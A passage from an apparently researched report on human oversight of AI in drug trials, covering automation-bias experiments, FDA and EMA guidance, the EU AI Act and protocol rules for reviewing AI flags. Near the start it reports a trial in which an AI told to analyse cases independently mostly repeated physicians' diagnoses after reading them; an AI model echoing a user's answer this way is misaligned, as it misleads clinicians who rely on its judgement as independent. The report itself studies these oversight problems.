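On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. But this AI was usually right, and it scored higher on its own than either group did with it. Following advice closely improves a score when the advice is good and should lower it when the advice is bad. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors, so they couldn't measure the effect of bad advice. However, in 8% of the cases where physicians saw the AI second, their scores for these decisions fell after they consulted it.

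An older mammography experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how large that effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The physicians at Imperial did far better, but their AI's errors were also far easier to see, so these two studies can't show how much of the gap is due to the physicians choosing their own doses before seeing the AI's advice.

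The AI's answer can also change when the clinician answers first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI may therefore agree with a clinician only because it has read the clinician's answer.

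### Explanations that reassure and explanations that send people back

In an eye-tracking study from Imperial, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found no clear increase in physicians' attention to the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe, though they had too few participants to rule one out. The results therefore give little sign that explanations help clinicians see why a recommendation is wrong, as they could in principle. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings didn't match how much they had looked at the explanations, so asking users whether explanations help is a poor test.

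Supporting evidence can even make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and the passages it cited. Before making a final choice, the physicians rated whether each passage supported the model's answer. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 errors and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

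In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought none of the passages supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. They also adopted correct advice more often when they thought a passage supported it (77%) than when they thought none did (34%).

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the ratings at random. A physician inclined to agree with the model may have rated its passages favorably for that reason. Still, the risk applies directly to the system for finding skin reactions, which shows excerpts from a patient's notes. An excerpt recording a new rash may be accurate and relevant without showing that the cancer drug caused it.

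In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a misleading response from the language model, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce this effect.

Explanations that direct people to the original evidence look more promising. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 clinically trained people whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was wrong on 6 of the 24 images. Some participants could open a card that told them which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for. When the AI was wrong, these participants spent longer on the X-ray and looked back and forth between it and the AI's answer more often than participants without the card did. The main analysis measured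 where people looked, so it doesn't show whether the extra checking helps people catch more errors.

Warnings about individual answers may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may be smaller in practice, because other models can probably spot an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one they would make themselves.

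### Wrongly sorted patients

A trial that sorts patients with AI may show doctors the same kind of label hundreds of times. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* tested whether physicians would notice if such labels were useless. It used 60 fictitious patients with meaningless labels, supposedly from an AI, that classed them as highly or less sensitive to a drug. Physicians chose whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered.

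In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive". The 105 physicians treated 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. They rated the drug 69.5 out of 100 for the labeled patients and 51 for the others, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The 118 physicians still rated it 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest. They were recruited through an online survey platform and had no medical details to consider, so doctors might do better with real patients. But the result is a reason to test an AI's groupings statistically instead of relying on investigators to notice errors.

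### Months of rare flags

The experiments also differ in how often the AI was wrong, which probably affects how alert people are.

| | How often the AI was wrong | Did clinicians answer first? | What they did when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 cases | Yes | Stopped 83% of extreme doses |
| Yi and colleagues | 5 of 100 images | Yes, three months earlier | Followed it in about a third of readings (16 of 49) |
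| Chanda and colleagues | About 1 in 8 answers (calculated) | Yes, just before | Kept a correct answer 65% of the time |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Not required | Scored 14 points lower across all six cases |

An investigator in a drug trial works at a much slower pace. Suppose she has ten participants who each visit every three weeks, and she uses the dosing software from the invented trial. In a year, she would have about 170 visits and see roughly 12 flags, three of them correct. The software would miss a needed dose reduction about once every three years.

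None of these experiments tests how people behave under those conditions. After months of mostly false flags, the investigator might start dismissing the correct ones, which is the opposite of automation bias. If the software were much more accurate, she might stop checking it. A one-hour session with six patients is too short to show which would happen, or how soon.

Dose reductions that the AI fails to flag are a separate problem. In the experiments, clinicians examined every case and usually had an AI answer for each one. A flagging system produces no flag at most visits, so the investigator would have to notice the side effect unprompted, and she might be less watchful because she expects the software to catch it.

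The experiments also had no drug and placebo arms, so they can't show whether reviewers catch errors equally well in each. Suppose a drug causes a rash that hints at who is taking it. Reviewers might then believe a false flag for liver damage in a participant with the rash but doubt it in one without. They would remove more false flags from the placebo arm than from the drug arm, and the trial would overstate the drug's side effects even if the AI made the same errors in both arms.

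## What regulators and ethics committees ask for

In the experiments on wrong AI advice, clinicians stopped some of the errors and let others through. Neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has set a general minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. Most of their guidance on AI in trials is not binding, and the binding duties come mainly from older laws that apply whatever software a trial uses.

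### Laws that already apply

In the United States, federal regulations cover informed consent, ethics committees and trials of investigational drugs (parts 50, 56 and 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations). An ethics committee can approve a trial only if its design keeps the risks to participants low and the expected benefits justify those risks. Investigators must follow the protocol and protect the people in their care. Before making a protocol change that significantly affects safety, a sponsor must normally send it to the FDA and get the ethics committee's approval.

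If the protocol already states which flags from the dosing software lead to which dose changes, an investigator who follows a flag for one participant is not amending the protocol. Replacing the model, or lowering the threshold at which it recommends a smaller dose, is probably an amendment, because it could change every participant's treatment.

Companies can't hand these duties over to software. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and procedures. When the FDA found gaps in its testing, company representatives allegedly said they didn't know about the requirements because the AI hadn't flagged them. That case was about manufacturing, but the same excuse would be no better from a trial investigator who missed a severe side effect.

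ICH E6(R3), the international standard for good clinical practice, covers AI under its rules on computerised systems and has no separate rules for it. Sponsors should test each system in proportion to the harm it could do to participants or to the trial's results, so a system that flags dose changes needs far more testing than one that books appointments. They should also record changes to the system and have a plan for when it fails. An oncologist remains responsible for the dose even after following a wrong flag.

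The standard's legal weight differs between the EU and the US. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors and investigators to follow the principles of good clinical practice and take appropriate account of the ICH guidelines. In the US the standard is guidance, although regulations there impose many of the same duties.

### The FDA's seven steps

The most detailed US advice on AI is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI used for drug discovery or for office tasks that affect neither patients nor results.

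The guidance sets out seven steps for deciding whether a model is credible enough for a particular job. Its main clinical example is an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use AI to predict which participants are at low risk, so that they can go home. The FDA's example stops at step 3, and the last four entries in the right-hand column extend it.

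| Step | What the sponsor does | Drug A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | States the question that the AI will help to answer | Who is at low risk and can go home after a dose? |
| 2. Context of use | States what the model does and what other evidence counts | The model sorts people by baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and nothing else affects the decision |
| 3. Model risk | Rates the AI's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision | Both are high, so the model risk is high |
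| 4. Plan | Describes the model, its data and how to test it | Test it on people from a Drug A trial that played no part in its training |
| 5. Testing | Carries out the plan | Count the people with reactions whom the model would have sent home |
| 6. Report | Records the results and any departures from the plan | Give the share of reactions it missed, with a confidence interval |
| 7. Decision | Judges whether the model is adequate for this use | Use it, add safeguards, change it or drop it |

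Model risk, in step 3, has two parts. Model influence is how much the AI's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence combines how serious the outcome of a wrong decision could be with how likely that outcome is. The sponsor rates the consequence without considering how the model will be used, so it can't lower the rating because the software is good.

The guidance also uses a factory example to show how other evidence can lower the risk. An AI checks the fill level of every vial of Drug B. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch, so the AI's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

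Spot checks protect trial participants less well than they protect people who receive drugs from a factory. A factory can test a sample of vials and reject the whole batch before anyone uses it. But by the time a radiologist re-reads a tenth of a trial's scans and finds that the AI often reports progression wrongly, some participants whose scans were not re-read may already have been taken off their drug.

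A human reviewer doesn't necessarily lower a model's influence. For example, the liver-biopsy tool AIM-NASH still has high influence because the pathologist has to accept scores that are one point away from her own.

For trials with human review, the most useful advice is in step 4, where the FDA recommends evaluating how well the person and the AI perform together, as well as the model itself. Testing only the software would not show whether investigators catch its mistakes, so sponsors need something like the Imperial College experiment, in which physicians faced doses that the researchers knew to be unsafe.

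### Drug A with numbers

Suppose 200 people join the Drug A trial and 20 of them would have the dangerous reaction. The AI correctly puts 18 of these in the high-risk group but wrongly puts 2 in the low-risk group. Of the other 180, it labels 144 as low risk and 36 as high risk. So 146 people go home, and 2 of them have a life-threatening reaction there.

The AI misses 10% of reactions, and that figure matters most. A sponsor could truthfully report that nearly 99% of the low-risk labels were correct, but 90% of people would have been fine if the trial had sent them home at random.

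Severe reactions are usually rare, so it is hard to measure the share of them that the model catches. If the sponsor tests the model on an earlier trial with 20 reactions and it catches all of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still goes down to about 83%, so it might miss one reaction in six. The FDA wants confidence intervals on all performance figures, and reviewers may learn more here from the interval than from the score. The FDA's guidance sets no minimum score, but the agency tells sponsors to set stricter criteria for riskier models and to discuss them with it early.

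If the evidence isn't good enough, step 7 offers several remedies. The sponsor can add other evidence, which reduces the AI's influence. Suppose a separate blood test detects 70% of the people who will react, and its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If participants go home only when both methods rate them low-risk, the average number sent home wrongly falls from 2 to 0.6, although more people stay in hospital unnecessarily. The sponsor can also add controls, such as a nurse who phones each participant that evening. It can also test more rigorously, add training data, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the proposed use.

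The FDA's example covers only harm to participants, but the sorting could also affect the trial's result. Nurses on a ward will notice mild reactions that people at home may never report. If the trial has a control arm and Drug A causes more of these reactions, more of them will go unrecorded in the drug arm, and the drug will look safer than it is.

The FDA's guidance was still listed as a draft in June 2026 on the agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and in July in the US health department's guidance database. No final version seems to have been published since. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, because sponsors may use another approach that satisfies the law.

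### Locked models and individual dosing in Europe

In September 2024, the EMA adopted a reflection paper on AI in the medicinal product lifecycle. The paper distinguishes high patient risk, where AI affects people's safety, from high regulatory impact, where AI substantially affects the evidence regulators rely on. AI that flags dose changes may mainly pose a patient risk, while AI that reads endpoints after treatment has ended may mainly have a regulatory impact. In either case, the EMA may want to examine the whole model, including its training data and development records, unless it has already qualified the method for that use.

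The EMA's paper is stricter than the FDA's draft about changing models in late-stage trials. It says statisticians should lock the model and every data-processing step, and document them in the analysis plan, before anyone opens the data that will test the drug. If anything changes afterwards, the EMA regards the results as post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence. It does not accept models that keep learning during such a trial.

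Suppose an AI reads the scans in a finished trial and the drug narrowly fails to show a benefit. The company then finds that the model has been mistaking scar tissue for tumour and fixes it, and the new readings show a significant benefit. The fix may be entirely justified, but the company had a reason to look only for errors that counted against the drug. Locking the model in advance prevents the company from correcting errors selectively after it has seen the result.

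Software that personalises doses is harder to fit into these rules. CURATE.AI, for example, redraws a patient's curve after each treatment cycle. Its developers could reasonably argue that the method of drawing the curve is locked even though the curve changes, but they would need to agree this with the EMA before a late-stage trial.

The reflection paper treats using AI to choose an individual's dose as high-risk for both patients and regulation. Developers should define what counts as a change to the approved dosing, because regulators must review any such change before use. Prescribers should get guidance they can assess critically, and there should be a fallback treatment plan in case the software fails, such as the return to ordinary dosing in the PRECISE CURATE.AI trial.

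The EMA also plans a guideline on AI in clinical development. Until it adopts one, the reflection paper is its most complete advice on AI in trials.

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development, which the FDA lists in *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. Under these principles, companies should design AI around people, state its context of use clearly, and involve experts from several fields. They should also follow relevant standards, build models soundly, document their data, and manage each model for as long as they use it. Two principles concern risk, one in the general approach and the other in assessing performance. The last is to provide clear, essential information about the AI.

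These ten principles are too general to settle a dispute about a particular trial. A sponsor could follow all of them and still let one hurried investigator review every flag. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) notes that the principles are voluntary but are meant to inform later rules in the EU and the US.

### When dosing software is an investigational device

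Software that guides treatment may legally be a medical device, and a trial that uses it may then have to follow device rules as well as drug rules. The FDA's draft guidance leaves this question to other documents and says only that the answer depends on the software's intended use.

US law exempts some software that advises doctors from medical device regulation, as long as the doctor can independently review the reasons for its advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that shows an oncologist a platelet count beside the protocol's dose table might qualify, but a neural network that recommends 85% of the standard dose without reasons she can check probably would not. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as tumour scans.

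Software that is a medical device generally counts as an investigational device when a study tests whether it is safe or effective. If it poses a significant risk, the sponsor needs both the ethics committee's approval and the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption. Otherwise, the committee's approval is usually enough, though the sponsor still has a shorter set of duties. The sponsor first judges the risk, the committee reviews that judgement, and the FDA can overrule them both.

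A program that sets chemotherapy doses would probably pose a significant risk, since an overdose can kill. The same company's scan reader might not, if it measured tumours only after treatment had ended. A physician's power to reject the dose would count in the dosing program's favour, but the experiments on wrong advice are a reason to give that power little weight unless the sponsor has tested how often physicians use it.

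European device law covers most software that informs treatment decisions. If the software isn't certified for how the trial uses it, the sponsor may need a device study alongside the drug trial.

### The EU AI Act's research exemption

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model a drug company builds only to measure tumours in its own trials probably falls under this exemption. Commercial scan-reading software that hospitals also use for ordinary patients does not, even when it reads a trial's scans. A second exemption covers testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

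It is less clear whether the AI Act's research exemption covers a model built for one trial that also steers participants' care. Its purpose is research, but the participants whose doses it changes are also patients. Even if the exemption applies, the laws on trials, devices and personal data still protect them.

Outside the exemptions, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs outside certification. Its makers will have to manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. As of December 2026, those duties don't yet apply. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027 for such products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028.

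### Ethics review and consent

The FDA's draft gives ethics committees little guidance because it leaves the protection of participants to other rules. In June 2025, the MRCT Center, a research-policy group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, worked with WCG, a company that runs ethics reviews, to publish a framework for these committees. It helps them work out which rules apply to a study involving AI and what to ask about the study. Its topics include consent, bias, models that change during a study, whether data could identify someone, and human oversight.

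A committee could turn those topics into practical questions for the sponsor. For the invented cancer trial, it might ask how often the AI reports progression in people whose disease is stable, whether the drug itself could raise that rate, and who looks at the scan before treatment stops. If the sponsor answered the last question with "a physician reviews all outputs," the committee would still need to know whether that physician sees the scan or just the AI's conclusion, and whether she has time to disagree.

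US regulations require consent forms to describe the procedures and identify any that are experimental. Like ICH E6(R3), they also require the form to cover foreseeable risks and, where relevant, the reasons participation might end early. They don't specifically require it to mention AI, but these requirements make it hard to leave out AI that can end treatment.

The woman with lung cancer would learn something useful from reading that software will check her scans, that over a year it wrongly reports growth in about one in 20 people whose cancer is stable, and that a radiologist will look at the scan before anyone stops her drug. She would learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "we may use artificial intelligence to analyse your data". A participant in the Drug A trial should know that software selected her to be sent home, and which symptoms mean she must come back at once.

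Consent forms could also say whether a participant can refuse the AI. If the software only prompts a doctor, refusal is easy to accommodate. If it measures the endpoint, human readers have to assess the people who refuse, so the trial measures outcomes in two ways. This does little damage to the results when refusals are rare and equally common in both arms, and that balance is more likely if people decide before randomisation.

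Ethics committees can sometimes waive consent. The board for the sepsis trial PRECISE did so partly because doctors kept the final decision. Both fluids in that trial were ordinary treatments, which also makes the waiver easier to defend. Doctors' final say would be a much weaker reason to waive consent for software that could take someone off a cancer drug, because a doctor can overrule a mistake only after noticing it.

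### Binding rules and advice

| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US regulations on consent, ethics committees and drug trials | Binding |
| US and EU device law | Binding if the software is a medical device |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | Binding |
| ICH E6(R3) | Guidance in the US; EU law requires sponsors and investigators to take account of it |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with research exemptions; high-risk duties for device software have not started |
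| FDA guidance on AI | Non-binding draft |
| EMA reflection paper | Advice |
| Joint EMA–FDA principles | Voluntary |
| MRCT Center and WCG framework | Advice from two private organisations |

The entries in the lower half of the table matter more than their status suggests, because they can affect whether a drug is approved. A company can legally change its AI after seeing the data, but if the EMA then refuses to accept the result as confirmatory, the company may have to run another trial.

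Advice can also become binding through the protocol. For example, no regulation requires a second radiologist to check every AI report of progression, but once a sponsor writes that check into the protocol and the ethics committee approves it, investigators have to carry it out.

### Trials that report to the FDA as they run

On 28 April 2026 the FDA announced two cancer trials that would send it safety signals and endpoints while still running. Companies normally collect and analyse trial data before submitting them, which can take years. The two trials are AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE, a mid-stage trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC, an early trial in people with limited-stage small cell lung cancer.

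In these trials, software compares incoming data with criteria that the FDA and the sponsor agreed on in advance and passes on only the relevant signals and endpoints, according to Becaris Publishing. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the software, from Paradigm Health, automates both data collection and analysis. It therefore does much the same job as the flagging systems in other trials, except that its flags also go to a regulator.

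The FDA said it had received and validated signals from TRAVERSE, and that this established that the method was technically feasible. It did not report how many events the software missed or wrongly reported. Events that don't meet the software's criteria aren't sent to the FDA, so someone would have to search the hospital records to find them.

Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, question how the FDA could discuss a signal with a sponsor who is supposed to stay blinded. They also point out that the agency would be doing something close to the data monitoring committee's job, and that it is unclear what would happen if the two disagreed.

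They also warn that repeated looks at the data can produce false findings. A single test of a useless drug, at the usual threshold, has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. If statisticians test the drug after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. Statistical methods can correct for this, but only if everyone agrees on the number and timing of the looks, or on a method that allows for continuous ones. Tobolowsky and Valentine doubt that FDA reviewers would keep to the trial's own analysis plan.

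Their last main objection is that early data are often wrong. A scan at week 8 might suggest progression in someone on immunotherapy, and the scan at week 16 might show that the change was only swelling. A conventional submission would contain both scans, but in a real-time trial the FDA could receive the false alarm two months before the correction. Still, a faster warning about a dangerous side effect could save lives. Real-time reporting is easier to justify for safety than for endpoints like progression, which take time to confirm.

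### The AI pilot for early trials

The FDA also asked for comments on a larger pilot. Its request, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), covers AI in early trials, including AI that helps to choose doses, monitor safety, sort patients and validate endpoints. In its press release, the FDA called this a pilot of real-time trials, but that term does not appear in the request.

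The FDA asks how to measure the time taken to detect a safety signal, how to notice when a model's performance drifts, and what to compare an AI-assisted trial with. It also asks how to assess agreement between decisions made with AI and traditional ones. Agreement alone would be a poor measure of success, for the same reasons as the acceptance rate in the CURATE.AI trials, and low agreement could even mean that the AI has found something doctors miss.

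Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that almost 240 organisations and individuals responded to the FDA about the pilot. The biotechnology trade group BIO couldn't tell whether the pilot's main aim was real-time reporting or wider use of AI. It asked how the FDA would separate AI that supports a human decision from AI that decides alone, and whether sponsors should disclose AI in protocols and consent forms. It also asked whether an AI recommendation about dosing or safety would trigger a protocol amendment. Existing law partly answers this last question, since a recommendation that the protocol already provides for shouldn't need an amendment.

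PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, asked that any AI the FDA uses in the pilot meet the same standards the agency sets for companies, and that a person review its output before it influences a decision. That seems fair, because a false safety signal could halt a trial whether it came from the FDA's software or a company's.

The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy thought the proposed three to six months was too short. Whether it is depends on what the AI does. Severe side effects often appear in the first weeks of treatment, so three months might be enough to test some dose flags. But with scans every six to eight weeks, a participant would have only one or two follow-up scans in that time, too few to show how well an AI detects progression.

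The pilot has also lost its main supporters, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh, who left soon after the announcement (Schell, *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*). Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said that AI remained a top priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). But Tala Fakhouri, a contact named on the 2025 draft guidance, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work.

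The FDA had planned to publish its selection criteria in July 2026 and choose participants in August, but no choices were public by November. In September the agency opened a separate scheme that doesn't test AI, the Expedited IND Pilot, which pairs drug companies with research institutions to speed up first trials in people. The FDA (2026) took applications until 30 October.

Another US health agency, ARPA-H, has started a more ambitious programme called SURPASS. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) describes plans for trials that run continuously and adapt as they go, with results analysed at any time and AI agents handling some operations. The programme's designers want statistical methods that stay valid however often someone looks at the data, which would answer one of the objections to real-time trials. Summaries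 of proposals were due on 30 November 2026.

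## What the protocol must say about human review of AI flags

The protocol's wording largely determines who looks at a flag, how soon, and what happens if nobody does. Public trial records often leave out these details. In the September 2026 study of 15 trial records by Woolley and colleagues, eight human and AI classifiers agreed least about human oversight. Their agreement on whether people supervised the AI as it acted averaged 4.1 out of 8, compared with 7.6 on whether the AI was a tool. They answered "uncertain" 47 times out of 120 on whether a person made a judgement before seeing the AI's output, more than for any other category.

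One of the trials used software to assess how people walked after a joint replacement. Each participant got a report and six exercises, and nurses removed any exercise that didn't suit the participant. Woolley and colleagues couldn't tell from the trial's record whether anyone had checked the report, or whether the nurses or the software had chosen the exercises. The researchers had picked some trials because their records looked hard to classify, and they didn't read the protocols, which may have been clearer.

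Published protocols contain more detail. In *Concordance with SPIRIT-AI guidelines in reporting of randomized controlled trial protocols*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) checked 12 protocols for cancer trials of AI against the general SPIRIT checklist of 2013 and SPIRIT-AI, the checklist for trials that test AI.

| What the protocol should cover | Protocols that covered it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| How the AI's output contributes to decisions | 12 |
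| Which version of the AI the trial uses | 8 |
| When to change or stop a participant's treatment | 8 |
| How to handle poor or missing data | 7 |
| Who does not know which treatment participants received | 7 |
| Plans to find and analyse the AI's errors | 6 |

All 12 protocols explained how the AI's output would contribute to decisions, but a protocol might meet that item with one sentence saying that a doctor will review the output. Only half planned to look for the AI's mistakes. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found similar gaps in the coverage of input data and AI errors among 21 other protocols. Unpublished protocols may be worse, since journal editors and reviewers haven't asked for corrections.

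### Three checklists for protocols

The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) is the current general checklist, with 34 items for any randomised trial. None mentions AI, but several apply to it. Protocols should describe how reliable and valid the trial's measuring instruments are, and an AI that measures tumours is one of those instruments. They should also give the criteria for changing a participant's dose, the role of any adjudication committee, and who sees interim results.

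In *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) add 15 items to the SPIRIT checklist for trial protocols. Their extension, SPIRIT-AI, asks investigators to state the AI's intended use, version, inputs and output, the expertise its users need, and how its output will affect care. Investigators should also plan to analyse the AI's errors or justify not doing so. When the group wrote the checklist, only seven trials of AI in healthcare had published results, and none had a published protocol. The group left out systems that keep learning during a trial because it knew of no real examples in healthcare.

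The SPIRIT-AI checklist covers "AI interventions", meaning health interventions that rely on AI to serve their purpose. A cancer drug doesn't rely on the software that reads the scans, so a drug trial can use AI to count its endpoints without strictly falling under SPIRIT-AI. Its sponsor would still be sensible to follow the checklist, but no item requires a deadline for reviewing a flag, a default action if nobody responds, or a check on participants the AI didn't flag.

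SPIRIT-DEFINE covers protocols for early trials that give groups of participants different doses and check safety along the way. Ursino, Villacampa and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT-DEFINE explanation and elaboration*, describe 17 new and 15 modified items. They cite evidence that fewer than 40% of such protocols included dose transition pathways, which show what dose would follow each possible set of results. *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols* warns that unclear protocols can put patients' safety at risk.

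Those pathways suit the continual reassessment method but not software that reads symptom reports, because that software has too many possible inputs to list. SPIRIT-DEFINE also covers finding a dose for a group, whereas a dose flag in a later trial concerns one person. A sponsor who followed all three checklists would still have to write most of the rules for reviewing flags.

### The AI's role, version and inputs

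The protocol should first state what the AI does and whether its output counts towards the trial's result. "AI-assisted reading" could mean that the AI's score is included in the average or that the AI's output only triggers a review by a second radiologist. A bad model does far more damage if its score is included in the average. The protocol should also state whether the AI's output is sent to the clinic.

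To identify a locked model, the protocol needs its thresholds and settings as well as its version number, and the software should record all of them with each flag. Otherwise, a company could keep the same version and lower the threshold for a flag, which would change how many participants the model flags. Cruz Rivera and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector whose protocol would call for removing a lesion only above an 80% probability.

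The protocol should set a minimum quality for input data and specify what happens when data fall below it. The software needs three possible results: a flag, no flag, and "unable to assess". Without the third, a missing blood test can look like a normal one, much as missing vital signs became zeros in the sepsis trial PRECISE. The SPIRIT-AI item on poor data first got 73% of the vote, short of the 80% it needed to join the checklist, then passed with 97% after the group reworded it.

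Statisticians should also count missing inputs separately in each arm. If a drug makes people too tired to fill in a questionnaire, the software will have less information about the participants most likely to need a lower dose.

### Who reviews the flag, and what they see first

Each flag needs one named reviewer and a deputy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a general template for documenting human oversight and tests it on four uses of AI. Applying it to a hiring example showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and each might leave it to the other. The same could happen in a trial if a flag went to both the oncologist and the sponsor's medical monitor.

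The protocol should state the reviewer's qualifications and training, including practice on cases where the AI is wrong. In the experiment by Qazi and colleagues, physicians still followed bad advice from the AI after twenty hours of general AI training. A short test with known errors would be better evidence that a reviewer can catch them than a certificate of attendance.

To preserve blinding, different people must review dose flags and endpoint flags. Dose flags can reveal who is taking the drug, so a radiologist who judges progression shouldn't see them. The investigator usually has to see them to treat the patient, which is a good reason not to let the investigator's reading of the scans decide the endpoint.

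Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the AI's result. There is only limited evidence that this makes them more accurate, but it lets the trial compare their judgements before and after they see the result. If a physician grades a side effect as 2, then sees the AI's grade of 3 and changes her mind, the trial can later check which grade was right. If she sees the AI's grade first, nobody can tell how much it influenced her.

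For dose flags, this order also helps the trial catch side effects that the software misses. Investigators have to grade side effects at every visit anyway, so a computer can compare their grades with the software's result even when there is no flag. It can then pick out visits where the investigator recorded a severe side effect and the software found nothing. The trial needs extra reviewers only to find mistakes that the investigator and the software both make.

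### Deadlines, overrides and disagreements

A flag that arrives on a Friday evening may still be unread when the participant takes her next dose. The protocol needs a deadline for review and a default action if the reviewer misses it, and the right default depends on the flag.

In the invented trial, the software raises 67 dose flags per 1,000 visits in the treated arm, of which 18 are correct. If nobody responded to any of them, a protocol that lowered the dose automatically would cause 49 needless reductions, while one that left the dose unchanged would give 18 full doses to people who needed less. Withholding the dose until a physician responds avoids both errors but causes a short delay. When the software flags a possible progression, continuing treatment is usually the safer default, because scans are weeks apart and stopping a drug that works is hard to undo.

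Reviewers need clear authority to reject a flag. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. An investigator who has to phone the sponsor before overruling the software is close to that position. Time pressure can have a similar effect, so the protocol or the reviewers' contract should allow enough time for each flag.

Reviewers should record a reason for each decision, whether they accept or reject the flag. In PRECISE, doctors had to give a reason only if they kept the original fluid, which made agreeing with the algorithm slightly easier. One sentence is enough, but it should say more than "agree" so that someone else can check the decision, for example "needs help dressing because of fatigue, confirmed with patient."

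The protocol should also say who settles a disagreement about a flag. For a dose, the investigator's decision should normally stand, because the investigator has examined the patient and is responsible for the patient's care. Another physician can review rejected flags afterwards. For an endpoint, two reviewers who don't treat the patient should decide, with a third to break ties. One person can't do both jobs well, because a doctor may have good reason to stop a drug before the disease meets the criteria for progression.

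### Checking participants the AI did not flag

The protocol should require human review of a random sample of participants the AI didn't flag, to find what it missed. Half of the 12 cancer protocols had no plan to analyse errors, and a plan that covers only flagged cases would only partly solve that problem.

In the invented trial, a sample of about 100 participants is enough to find some missed progressions, but even a fairly large sample can be falsely reassuring about dose flags. If a physician reviews 300 unflagged visits and finds no missed reductions, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is still 1% of unflagged visits. Since only 2% of all visits call for a reduction, the software could be missing nearly half of the reductions needed.

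A targeted sample of unflagged visits can find more missed reductions than a random sample of the same size. Suppose half of the missed reductions fall in the 5% of unflagged visits where a blood result is near a threshold or the participant reports a new symptom. Reviewers would find one in about every 47 of those visits, compared with about every 470 visits picked at random. The trial still needs some random cases, because a targeted sample can't reveal mistakes in visits that nobody thought to target. The protocol should state how the computer picks each visit, so that statisticians can weight the results correctly.

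### Errors by arm and the data monitoring committee

Investigators in a double-blind trial can't compare the AI's errors between arms because they don't know which patients are in which arm. An independent statistician has to make the comparison and show the results to the data monitoring committee. The protocol should list what the committee sees, including flags, rejected flags, missed deadlines and errors found in the samples, all by arm. It should also name the subgroups to compare, such as those defined by hospital, scanner type, language or sex.

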